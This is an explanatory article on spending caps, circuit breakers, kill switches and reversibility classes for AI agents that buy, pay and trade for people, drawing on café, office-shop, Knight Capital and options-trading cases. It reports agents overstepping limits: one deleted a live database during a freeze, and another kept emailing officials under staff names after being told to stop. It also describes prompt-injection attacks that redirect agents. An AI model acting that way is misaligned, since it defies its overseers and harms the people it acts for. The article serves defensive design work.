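# Fail-safes and circuit breakers for autonomous agents acting on users' behalf

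## What fail-safes and circuit breakers are

Fail-safes and circuit breakers for autonomous agents are controls that limit the damage software can do while it buys, trades, negotiates or pays on someone else's behalf. An agent is a program built around an AI model that can plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, who bears the losses. Agents still make mistakes that a human buyer would rarely make, and they can repeat a mistake many times before anyone checks.

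A small example comes from a café in Stockholm in 2026, where the start-up Andon Labs put an agent nicknamed Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, in charge of hiring, permits and purchasing. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) lists 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves among Mona's purchases. According to Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, Mona probably reordered because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of an old order no longer fits, the agent has no trace of having placed it and orders again.

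The same fault could run further in a business with more money in its account and no staff to notice the extra deliveries. Suppose a shop has an agent that places about 12 orders a day, at about $60 each, from an account holding $20,000. It normally spends about $720 a day, so the account would last nearly 28 days. One afternoon the stock system stops updating while it shows that the shop is out of paper bags. The agent orders some, checks the stock, reads the same figure and orders again. Each order looks valid to the supplier and the bank.

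### What each control would do to the loop

A *fail-safe* is any design that brings a system to a state of limited harm when something goes wrong. Caps, circuit breakers and kill switches can all be parts of a fail-safe, but they respond to failures differently.

A *cap* is a fixed limit on what the agent may spend, commit or expose, which software checks before each action. A daily cap would end the shop's loop even if nobody recognised it as a loop, because the payment system would refuse the first order that took the day's total over the limit. But the agent can still waste everything up to the cap. Mona's ten small orders might well have fitted under any cap large enough for a café's normal wholesale bills.

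A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically stops a class of actions, or *trips*, when a measured signal crosses a threshold. Mona placed ten orders in 48 hours, so at least five fell within one of the two days. A breaker set to trip at the fourth order to the same supplier in a day would have stopped Mona partway, however small the sums. But a breaker may react only after the money is spent. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks that run up an agent's bill for model use, includes a "cost circuit breaker" that ends a session once the total cost passes a set level. It stops later calls but doesn't limit the size of the call that tripped it. Such a breaker needs to be paired with a cap, because a single huge order can do harm before the breaker has anything to measure.

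A *kill switch* is a stop that a person triggers by hand. It is useful for problems that nobody wrote a rule for. Mona, for instance, emailed the city's alcohol licensing department under an employee's name, then did it again under another employee's name after staff told it to stop. The weakness of a kill switch is delay, because someone has to notice the problem first. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices, staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and its AI manager had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence".

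The *safe state* is the condition in which a stop leaves the agent and its unfinished business. Stopping can itself cause harm. On days when Mona missed the bakeries' deadlines, the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu, and a halt on all purchasing would have done the same for as long as it lasted. A better safe state for that café would block new orders for disposables but let a standing bread order continue. The shop's owner likewise has to decide what happens to bags already paid for, deliveries in transit and ordinary orders that fall due during the halt.

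### From electrical panels to software

The circuit breaker began as an electrical switch that opens by itself when too much current flows, before the wiring overheats. Finance borrowed the idea after October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent in a day. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) found that an initial decline had set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by institutions whose strategies called for selling as prices fell, and that this selling prompted more of the same. It recommended circuit breakers, and the exchanges adopted coordinated trading halts in 1988. In *Testimony of Arthur Levitt*, Levitt (1998), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, described the halts as a "breather" for investors and markets. An agent stuck in a loop is fairly similar to this cycle of selling, though it may be looping without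 other participants.

Programmers adapted the idea to calls between programs. When one program calls another across a network and the second hangs, the waiting calls pile up and can bring down the first program too. Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007) popularised a remedy, and *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, shows how to code it. The programmer wraps the risky call in a small object that counts failures. Once the failures pass a threshold, the object immediately returns an error without making the call. Some smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold assets and move them only by their own rules, have a comparable pause mechanism. "Circuit breakers" is also the name of a different technique, a 2024 training method that interrupts a language model's harmful outputs.

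### Closed, open and half-open

A software breaker has three states, whose names follow electrical usage, in which current flows through a closed circuit. While the breaker is *closed*, it lets actions pass and keeps its count. When the count crosses the threshold, the breaker becomes *open* and blocks every action it guards. After a waiting period, it becomes *half-open* and lets a few test actions pass. If they succeed, it closes again; if one fails, it reopens and restarts the wait. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* says the wait gives the system time to fix whatever caused the failures. An electrical breaker has no half-open state and stays off until a person resets it.

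The example code in *Circuit Breaker* trips after five timeouts with no success in between, and allows a test call a tenth of a second later. Copied unchanged, it would not help the shop, because it counts failed calls and resets the count after each success, and the order for paper bags succeeds every time. A breaker for a purchasing agent has to track something else, such as the number of orders or their similarity. Testing in the half-open state also becomes more expensive, because the test is a real purchase of about $60 rather than a nearly free call to a server.

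"Closed" means nearly the opposite when engineers say that a system *fails closed*. A closed breaker lets actions through, whereas a system that fails closed refuses actions when its safety check cannot run, for example because the database of past orders is down. A system that *fails open* lets them through unchecked. An owner who wants protection even when the order counter crashes should therefore ask for a breaker that fails closed, which switches to its open state when the crash happens.

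### The path of a delegated action

An order passes from the principal to the agent, then to a tool, an enforcement point and finally the counterparty. The tool is the function the agent calls to submit an order or a payment. The *enforcement point* is the component that can refuse the action, such as a payment gateway, a broker, a card issuer or a smart contract. The counterparty is the other party to the deal. The order can be stopped at each of these places, but some stops are more dependable than others.

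| Place on the path | In the shop | How an order can stop there | What can defeat the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The owner | The owner withholds approval or uses the kill switch | The owner is asleep, or approves without reading |
| Agent | The AI model and its instructions | The model follows an instruction not to buy | The model misreads, loses or disregards the instruction |
| Tool | The function that submits orders | The function rejects the request | The agent has another way to pay |
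| Enforcement point | The bank or card issuer | The issuer refuses the payment | The order is foolish but within the rules |
| Counterparty | The supplier | The supplier cancels or refunds | The supplier has shipped the goods, or says no |

The instruction to the agent is the weakest of these. In July 2025 an agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, although it had acknowledged the order not to touch that database. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending limits for agents, notes that nothing in the execution path enforced the freeze. The paper also reports a defect of the same kind in its own software, even though every setting an operator could inspect was correct. Asking which test fails if someone deletes the enforcement would have exposed the defect. Anyone buying an agent with "built-in limits" could ask the vendor the same question.

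Adding a second agent as supervisor does not obviously help. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager that had to approve its financial decisions, and the manager granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic also gave Claudius no payment interface, which was a firmer control because a human had to step in before every purchase.

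Human approval can also fail. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes how an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs in November 2026 that had not been on his shopping list. The agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart, but according to the agent, Smith himself had checked out. At 12 orders a day, the shop's owner would face the same tedious approval screen more than 4,000 times a year.

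Most of the protection therefore depends on the enforcement point. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that hard limits, such as spending caps, lists of approved counterparties and the right to revoke access, should sit as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even when the software directing the agent misbehaves. The argument is persuasive for anything a simple rule can decide. An issuer can compare an amount with a cap or a payee with a list, but it cannot tell that the shop already has a storeroom full of paper bags, so Gong leaves judgements about context to other checks and to people.

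### How agents go wrong

Loops are the best-documented failure. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) uses the public issue trackers of software projects to document 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, the worst of which cost one user about $2,150. These were bills for running AI models, not for goods. A wider catalog of 110 entries also includes missing safeguards and requests for them, and retry loops are its largest group, with 27. The catalog shows that overruns recur across many products, but it cannot show how common they are because Khan searched specifically for failures.

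Misread instructions are harder to spot from outside, because the result looks like an ordinary purchase. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test in which the card company Visa had 22 agents make 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. The agents succeeded about 57 percent of the time, and the two best succeeded 82 percent of the time. The simulated shoppers mentioned only some of their requirements, such as a 30-day return window, and the agents had to draw out the rest. Many bought the wrong product. A breaker that counts orders would not react to one unsuitable television at a normal price, and a spending cap would at most limit how much was spent on it.

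An outsider can place instructions for the agent in a web page, product listing or email, such as a request to send payment to a new account, and the model may act on them as though the principal had written them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Gong notes that a smart contract can enforce a spending limit in such a case but cannot by itself determine whether a malicious page has manipulated the agent.

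Data can be wrong without anyone acting maliciously, as when the shop's agent reasons sensibly from an incorrect stock figure. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, but they thought the eggs would explode in it.

A counterparty can also talk an agent into a bad deal. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at the Wall Street Journal, which hosted one of Anthropic's shop agents, got it to give away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Anthropic suspects that many of its agents' problems stem from their training to be helpful, which led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Better prompts reduced unwise discounts at Anthropic's own offices, but staff kept finding new tricks. If the sales software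 enforced a minimum price, it would hold whatever the customer told the agent.

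## Working out the worst loss an agent can cause

Before choosing a cap or a breaker, an owner needs to know how much the agent could lose if unrestrained. The owner starts with the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys, cards and logins it uses to act. The owner then lists every action those credentials allow, including those the agent isn't meant to take, and estimates the cost of the worst outcome of each.

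### Listing what the credentials allow

An agent can often do much more than its job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in projects called repositories. Its user wants a summary of the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user logs the agent in with an older, broad type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository the user can reach. As an example of the possible harm, the paper cites a report that a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private repositories.

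Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's *effective authority* as everything it can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. The indirect part is easy to overlook. For example, an agent with an email login could use it to spend money, by resetting a password on a supplier's website or accepting a contract.

Unused permissions belong on the list too. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) compares them to a bank's undrawn credit lines. A bank counts part of the unused credit it has promised as exposure, because customers may draw on it when they get into trouble. Likewise, an agent's unused permissions tend to come into use when an attacker goes looking for them.

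Suppose the shop's owner has given the purchasing agent unlimited access to the bank account, an email address and a web browser.

| Action the credentials allow | What the owner had in mind | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a known supplier | About 12 orders a day at $60 | The whole $20,000 |
| Pay someone new | Nothing | The same $20,000, sent to a stranger |
| Sign up for a service | Nothing | Instalments on any number of contracts |
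| Cancel a standing order | Nothing | Lost sales until the owner restores it |

The owner might object that most of these outcomes are unlikely and should be weighted by their probability. Nagaraj and Lee calculate expected harm this way, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by the exposure it can reach. Severity is lower when the harm is more likely to be detected in time and repaired.

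These factors tend to get worse together. An attack makes a harmful action more likely, hides it from whoever is watching and widens the agent's reach. In the paper's simulation of 500,000 episodes, multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per episode, but the true average was $1,775, and one episode in a thousand cost more than about $373,000. The inputs were illustrative, so the dollar figures don't describe any real agent. An expected loss is better suited to deciding how much protection to buy than to setting a limit, for which the owner needs to know the loss when everything goes wrong.

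### The estimate

Once a fault begins, the agent goes on losing money until someone or something notices and then manages to stop it. Stopping it prevents new actions, but the old ones can still cost money. This gives an upper limit on the loss:

worst loss ≤ *r* × (*n* + *s*) + *P* + *C*

Here *r* is the highest rate at which the agent can lose money, *n* is the time it takes to notice the fault, and *s* is the further time it takes to stop. *P* is the most that open positions can still lose. A position is anything owned or owed whose value moves with a market. *C* is the total of commitments that fall due later, such as subscriptions.

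The limit holds only if the owner fills in the terms strictly. The rate must be the fastest the enforcement point allows, which may be far above the agent's normal pace. The time to stop runs until the last bad action goes out, which may be well after someone presses the stop button if orders are queued. Refunds count only if the owner is certain to get them, and a loss already included in the rate should not appear again under open positions.

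Automating the stop shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves a limit for a system that halts an agent once its count of unauthorised actions reaches a budget *B*, where up to *m* actions can run between checks. The count is at most *B* − 1 at the last check the agent passes, and up to *m* more unauthorised actions can go through before the next one, so the total is at most *B* + *m* − 1. If the shop's breaker halts at four unauthorised orders but checks only after every ten orders, up to 13 unauthorised orders can get through, costing $780 rather than $240.

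The proof requires a count that never goes down, so it does not apply to a breaker that resets after each success. It also covers only actions that the check can detect as unauthorised. For other actions, which could easily include a valid-looking order for unneeded paper bags, the paper gives bounds that hold on average or with high probability.

### The shop with no limits

Say the stock system freezes at 4 p.m. and the agent orders $60 of paper bags every minute. If the owner notices at 5 p.m. and needs another 15 minutes to cut off the agent's access, the loop costs 75 × $60, or $4,500. If the owner doesn't look until 8 the next morning, the formula gives more than $57,000, but the account runs out of money after 333 orders, at about 9:33 p.m., so the balance limits the loss, though nobody chose it for that purpose.

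A single action could do more damage than a loop, though. Nothing stops this agent from placing one order for $20,000 or sending the whole balance to an account named in a fraudulent email. The money would be gone at once, so noticing within a minute would be no better than noticing the next day. Quick detection is worthwhile only if something also limits the size of each payment.

Open positions add nothing if the owner treats the bags as worthless, because the estimate already includes their full price. Commitments are harder to limit. One service at $100 a month with a 12-month minimum adds $1,200, for a worst loss of $21,200. But the bank balance doesn't limit how many contracts the agent can accept, since signing up may cost nothing on the day. Fifty of them would add $60,000, which the shop might still owe after its account is empty.

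The estimate for this shop has no firm upper limit until the owner takes away the agent's ability to sign contracts. Even before anyone writes any rules, giving the agent a separate account holding about a week's spending, around $5,000, would cut the possible loss of cash by three-quarters.

Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), mainly a study of academic trading agents, notes that real payments are subject to transaction limits, authentication and fraud scoring, whether the payer is a human or an agent. The owner shouldn't lower the worst-loss estimate to account for these protections without knowing their thresholds. The trading agents in the study had less protection, because none of the published systems enforced a loss limit outside the model.

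### Knight Capital

The best-documented case of rate multiplied by time involved no AI. Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its automated systems sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

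The system was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signalled to this code that an order was complete, and did not retest the code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, so when flagged orders reached the eighth server, the old code ran with no signal to stop it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this information to the router. The shop's agent is in a similar position when it keeps reading the same frozen stock figure.

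212 customer orders set off 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short (without owning them) about $3.15 billion of others.

Dividing the loss by the time gives roughly $10 million a minute. That is a fair measure of what each minute's delay cost, but Knight didn't lose the money that evenly. The router was building up about $148 million of unwanted positions a minute, and Knight eventually lost about 7 percent of their total value. Much of the loss therefore belongs under open positions in the estimate. After the router was stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars of shares whose prices could move, and its own trading had already moved many of those prices.

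Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened, so most of the 45 minutes went on stopping the router rather than detecting the problem. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technical staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too and made things worse.

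Knight's staff could also have known about the problem sooner. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC found several controls missing or disconnected:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure halted the router when its own behaviour became abnormal.
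- The account in which the position built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to any control that could block orders.
- The main risk monitor relied on people to watch it. It showed positions without showing the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- A limit on order prices did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened.

At the router's average pace, the account would have passed the unconnected $2 million limit in about a second. The same 7 percent loss on a $2 million position would have cost Knight about $140,000, plus the cost of any orders already on their way.

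Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### What the market access rule requires

By then, US law already required such controls. The SEC adopted the market access rule in 2010, and brokers had to comply from 2011. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also be reasonably designed to reject orders that appear erroneous because their price or size is out of range or because they look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial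 checks, review the whole system at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify that it complies.

Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC considered this error unintentional. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

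Brokers that are legally required to set limits can still set poor ones. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, lists failings that include setting unreasonable thresholds, exempting certain types of order, and letting an exchange set the broker's limits. FINRA also criticises firms for relying on several controls without considering their combined effect. The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Five agents that can each lose $1,000 can lose $5,000 between them, and if they run on the same model, they may well fail on the same day.

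### Bounded and unbounded loss

The market access rule is mostly about how much a firm trades, but for some trades the amount is a poor guide to how much the firm could lose. A loss is *bounded* if the terms of the deal set a maximum. Someone who pays $60 for paper bags can lose at most $60 on them. A loss is *unbounded* if the terms set no maximum, as when a trader sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later at whatever price they have reached.

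When an agent trades options, a change that looks minor can turn a small, bounded loss into a huge one. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives an example using puts. A put lets its holder sell 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. Whoever sells the put collects a fee and must buy the shares at the strike if the holder chooses to sell, even if the shares have become worthless.

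Suppose an agent bets that a stock won't fall. It sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95, collecting a net $1 a share. If the stock collapses, the agent has to buy at $100 but can sell at $95. It loses $5 a share less the $1 it collected, or $400 on a 100-share contract. This pair of trades is a put spread, and the put the agent bought is the protective leg.

Now suppose the agent leaves out the protective leg. It has the same view of the market and still sells one contract, but if the stock goes to zero it loses $99 a share, or $9,900. (This assumes the fee is still $1. In practice the agent would collect slightly more because it doesn't buy the second put, so it would lose slightly less.) A limit of one contract per order would allow both trades.

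The $9,900 is still a bounded loss, because a share price cannot fall below zero. But a call lets its holder buy shares at the strike, so an agent that sells one without owning the shares may have to buy them at the market price, which has no upper limit. *P* in the estimate then has no upper limit either, however quickly someone stops the agent from trading further.

People make this mistake too. Wang and Saxena cite an investment fund that was selling natural-gas options without protection in 2018 when the gas price jumped 18 percent. Its clients, about 290 people, lost everything in their accounts, and the fund warned them that they might still owe the broker money.

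An attacker may be able to lead an agent into the same position without telling it anything false. The protective leg costs money and usually expires unused, so an article could accurately describe it as a drag on returns. A filter that looks for lies or hidden commands would find nothing wrong. Wang and Saxena therefore want brokers to calculate the maximum loss of the whole order before accepting it, and of each leg separately, because a spread is unprotected if only the sold leg goes through. This seems right to me, because a broker can tell that $9,900 is more than $400 without knowing how the agent reasoned.

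 The calculation uses only the order itself, so it works whatever the agent has read.

Human approval is less reliable here. Two of the broker products in the study require the customer to approve every order, yet both still allow an unbounded loss. An order for a spread without its protective leg looks routine to the person approving it, and it brings in money.

### How exposed today's options agents are

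To find out how common these dangers are, Wang and Saxena screened 765 GitHub repositories and found 215 that contained eligible options agents. They scored 26 systems in depth: eight interfaces through which brokers let agents trade, two academic systems, and 16 open-source projects. Seven of the open-source projects had at least 20 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and they picked the other nine to cover a range of designs.

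| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Can trade with no mandatory human step | Can reach unbounded loss | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Open source, 20 stars or more | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, fewer than 20 stars | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

Of the 17 systems that can trade without a mandatory human step, ten have no gate. The other seven have one that the agent can clear on its own, that is off by default, or that a documented setting removes. The broker tastytrade, for instance, requires a trial run before each order, but the agent that requests the trial run can also use the resulting token to place the order. The trial run may catch an agent's careless mistakes, but it won't stop an agent that an attacker is directing.

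A pre-trade limit does not always bound the possible loss. The authors count ten systems as having such a limit, but they include mandatory human confirmation as well as caps on size, value or loss. By their count, four of the 13 systems that can reach an unbounded loss have a size cap that doesn't bound it. Only four of the 22 systems that can place orders calculate and enforce a maximum loss before placing one. Webull's interface includes controls on the value and quantity of orders, but the code that checks option orders never calls them.

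The broker's policy often matters more than the agent's code, so an owner can learn more about the worst loss from the account's permissions than from the agent's advertised features. Alpaca and Robinhood don't offer uncovered options to agents, so an agent trading there cannot incur an unbounded loss through the documented route. It can still lose a lot, for example by having to buy shares at the strike price just after they have crashed. Some open-source agents accept uncovered option sales without any check, so their worst loss depends entirely on what the connected account permits.

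These scores come from public documents and code, so a safeguard that a company runs but doesn't publish counts as missing, and one that it documents but has switched off counts as present. Each score is for the most permissive configuration available, including the highest level of options trading the account could have, so "can reach unbounded loss" doesn't mean that an ordinary customer's agent can do so today. One person did the initial scoring, with help from language models for the 13 systems added later, and no second person scored the systems independently. The scores don't cover trading firms' private agents.

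The study also did not attack any running agent, so it cannot show how often one would drop a protective leg. It found no public report of a loss by an autonomous options agent. But most of these systems are very new. Of the 215 eligible repositories, 198 date from 2026, and 129 of them appeared in the two weeks around a single programming contest.

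## Deciding which actions can be undone and which must wait

An agent's permissions determine what it may do, but not whether anyone can repair its mistakes. The shop's agent might use one email login to edit a draft, order paper bags and tell a supplier the highest price the shop would pay. The shop can restore the draft in seconds and may be able to return the bags for a refund, less a fee, but it can't make the supplier forget the price.

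Changing the draft back is *exact restoration*, which leaves everything as it was. Returning the bags is *compensation*. This is a further action, such as a refund or a cancelling order, that leaves the principal in an acceptable position, usually at some cost. Revealing the price is a *disclosure*, which can't be reversed, since deleting the sent email removes only the shop's copy.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The principal must already have the power to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A mistaken payment to a supplier meets only the first condition. The bank statement shows the old balance to the cent, but the account owner can't restore that balance alone, and the supplier already has the money.

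### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a default policy for each. The shop's examples are additions.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Read the stock figure |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the recorded state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify | Change a reorder level in the shop's own stock file, which keeps old versions |
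| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget | Order $60 of paper bags from a supplier that takes returns for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Cancel the standing bread order |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act alone | Email the customer list to a stranger |

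The agent may still take an R4 action if the principal explicitly authorises it. An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an unclassified action counts as R4. Details of an action can also change its class. An order for plain bags may be R2, but the same order with the shop's name printed on the bags is probably R4, because the supplier can't resell them.

The owner can sometimes move an action down a class by saving a copy of a file before the agent edits it. If the software can't confirm that it saved the copy, the action returns to its original class. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

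An action in a low class can still cause a large loss. If the supplier keeps 10 percent of the price on returns, returning the bags from the 75 looped orders costs $450, and returning a single $20,000 order costs $2,000. The owner still needs a limit on order size, even though all these orders are compensable.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. They rated 333 as having no effect. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 115, more than half, as irreversible.

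These ratings are drafts prepared with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and matched the draft on only 75 of 148 tools, or 50.7 percent. Sufi rated 67 of the others more severely and six more mildly. Agreement was lowest for the "restorable" label, which the draft gave to 31 tools and Sufi confirmed for only one. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, so an owner who reads "restorable" in a vendor's documentation should ask what the vendor assumed.

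Restoring a file to an earlier version can erase work done since. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the researchers then restored the copy from before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work every time. The shop would lose a delivery record in the same way if the agent garbled the stock file at 4 p.m., an employee entered the delivery at 4:30, and the owner then restored the version from before the agent's edit. In the experiment, merging the changes saved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits touched the same line, the merging procedure left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

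### What a gate based on the classes would catch

To see how such a gate might perform, Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks and worked out where different rules would have paused for approval. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in what the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could tie the harm to a particular action in 29 of those 47.

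A simple rule that asks before the agent changes anything would have paused 18 of those 29 actions. Their own gate, which also keeps track of the session, would have paused all 29. Once the agent has read any data, this gate treats every action that could send information out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. It catches the 11 extra actions because it treats fetching a web page as a possible leak. The address the agent requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site, even though fetching a page looks like reading.

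Over 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have requested approval 1,904 times (about 1.6 per run), only nine more than the simple rule. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. A narrower rule covering only the most severe actions would have cut the requests to 1,087 but paused just nine of the 29 harmful actions.

All the runs come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer agents may behave differently. The replay also can't show what would have happened after each pause, and a pause prevents harm only if the person asked to approve the action refuses.

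### Compensation step by step

The standard method of compensation comes from databases. A database usually treats a transaction as all or nothing and locks the records it uses until the transaction finishes, so a job that takes hours holds up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a job into smaller transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which finishes and releases its records straight away. The programmer pairs each one, except the last, with a compensating transaction C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ₋₁. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

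- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, in which every step succeeds
- T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁, in which the job stops after step *j* and the system works backwards through the compensations

Suppose a purchase by the shop has three steps. The supplier reserves the bags (T₁), a courier reserves a delivery slot (T₂) and the shop pays (T₃). If the payment fails, the software cancels the slot (C₂) and then releases the bags (C₁). It could also recover forwards by retrying the payment, which makes more sense if the bank's website was only down for a minute.

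A compensation reverses the effect of a step without restoring the old data. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, the system cancels a seat booking by subtracting one from the current number of reservations. Restoring the number from before the booking would erase any bookings and cancellations made since.

The last step needs no compensation because no later step can fail, so it is the natural place for the step that is hardest to reverse, in this case the payment. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) similarly advise that agents postpone irreversible steps and that tools be built to offer a way to compensate. They point out that a more capable model doesn't help once a payment has settled.

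A saga protects the shop from a purchase that fails halfway, but in the paper-bag loop all 75 purchases are completed, so nothing triggers compensation until someone decides that they were a mistake. The owner can then cancel them quickly only if the software kept a list of them. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends recording, at each step, what the system did and how to reverse it.

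### Why restoring the agent can repeat a payment

Developers often deal with a crash by restoring the agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its working state. Restoring the agent does not reverse its bank transfers. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends Bob $500, crashes, and is restored to a point just before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

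Banks guard against duplicate payments by having the sender attach a unique reference to each payment and ignoring any second request with the same reference. An ordinary program resends the same reference, but a language model writes the request again and may make up a new one. In a test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs that included a restore and in none of the ten that didn't.

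Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log, outside the agent, of every irreversible action already carried out. When a restored agent tries to repeat a payment, the log returns the old receipt and no money moves. They had not built this system when they proposed it, and it would use another language model to judge whether two requests are for the same payment. That model could be wrong. A shop could avoid part of the problem more simply by having ordinary software assign each order a reference and store it before the agent tries to pay.

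Developers can't assume that their framework, the software that runs the agent and its tools, will prevent actions from being repeated when a run resumes. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five popular frameworks and found that no two behaved alike. LangGraph did not repeat finished work after a pause for human approval, but it did after a crash. CrewAI reran completed steps, contrary to its documentation. Khan also had several processes resume the same paused run at once. In most tests, every process carried out the approved action, so a single approval could release several payments.

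Restoring an agent also often fails to fix the original fault. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would follow again. The shop's agent, restored to 3:59 p.m., would soon read the same frozen stock figure and start ordering bags.

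Few agents have anything better. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory or other stored state and found that 27 offered any kind of rollback. That figure includes systems that only correct a stored fact, so fewer could reverse a purchase. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 38 agent systems in practical use, most of them coding tools, and found none that compensates for what an agent has done in outside systems. Of 128 public reports of recovery in real use, 19 described a full recovery. Most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, which people write when something breaks, so they don't show how often recovery fails. But the shop's owner should assume that an off-the-shelf agent won't undo or make up for what it has done.

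### Refusing, or waiting

If nobody can reverse an action, the controls have to work before it happens. The owner can set the enforcement point to block the action, delay it so that someone can cancel it, or require a person's approval.

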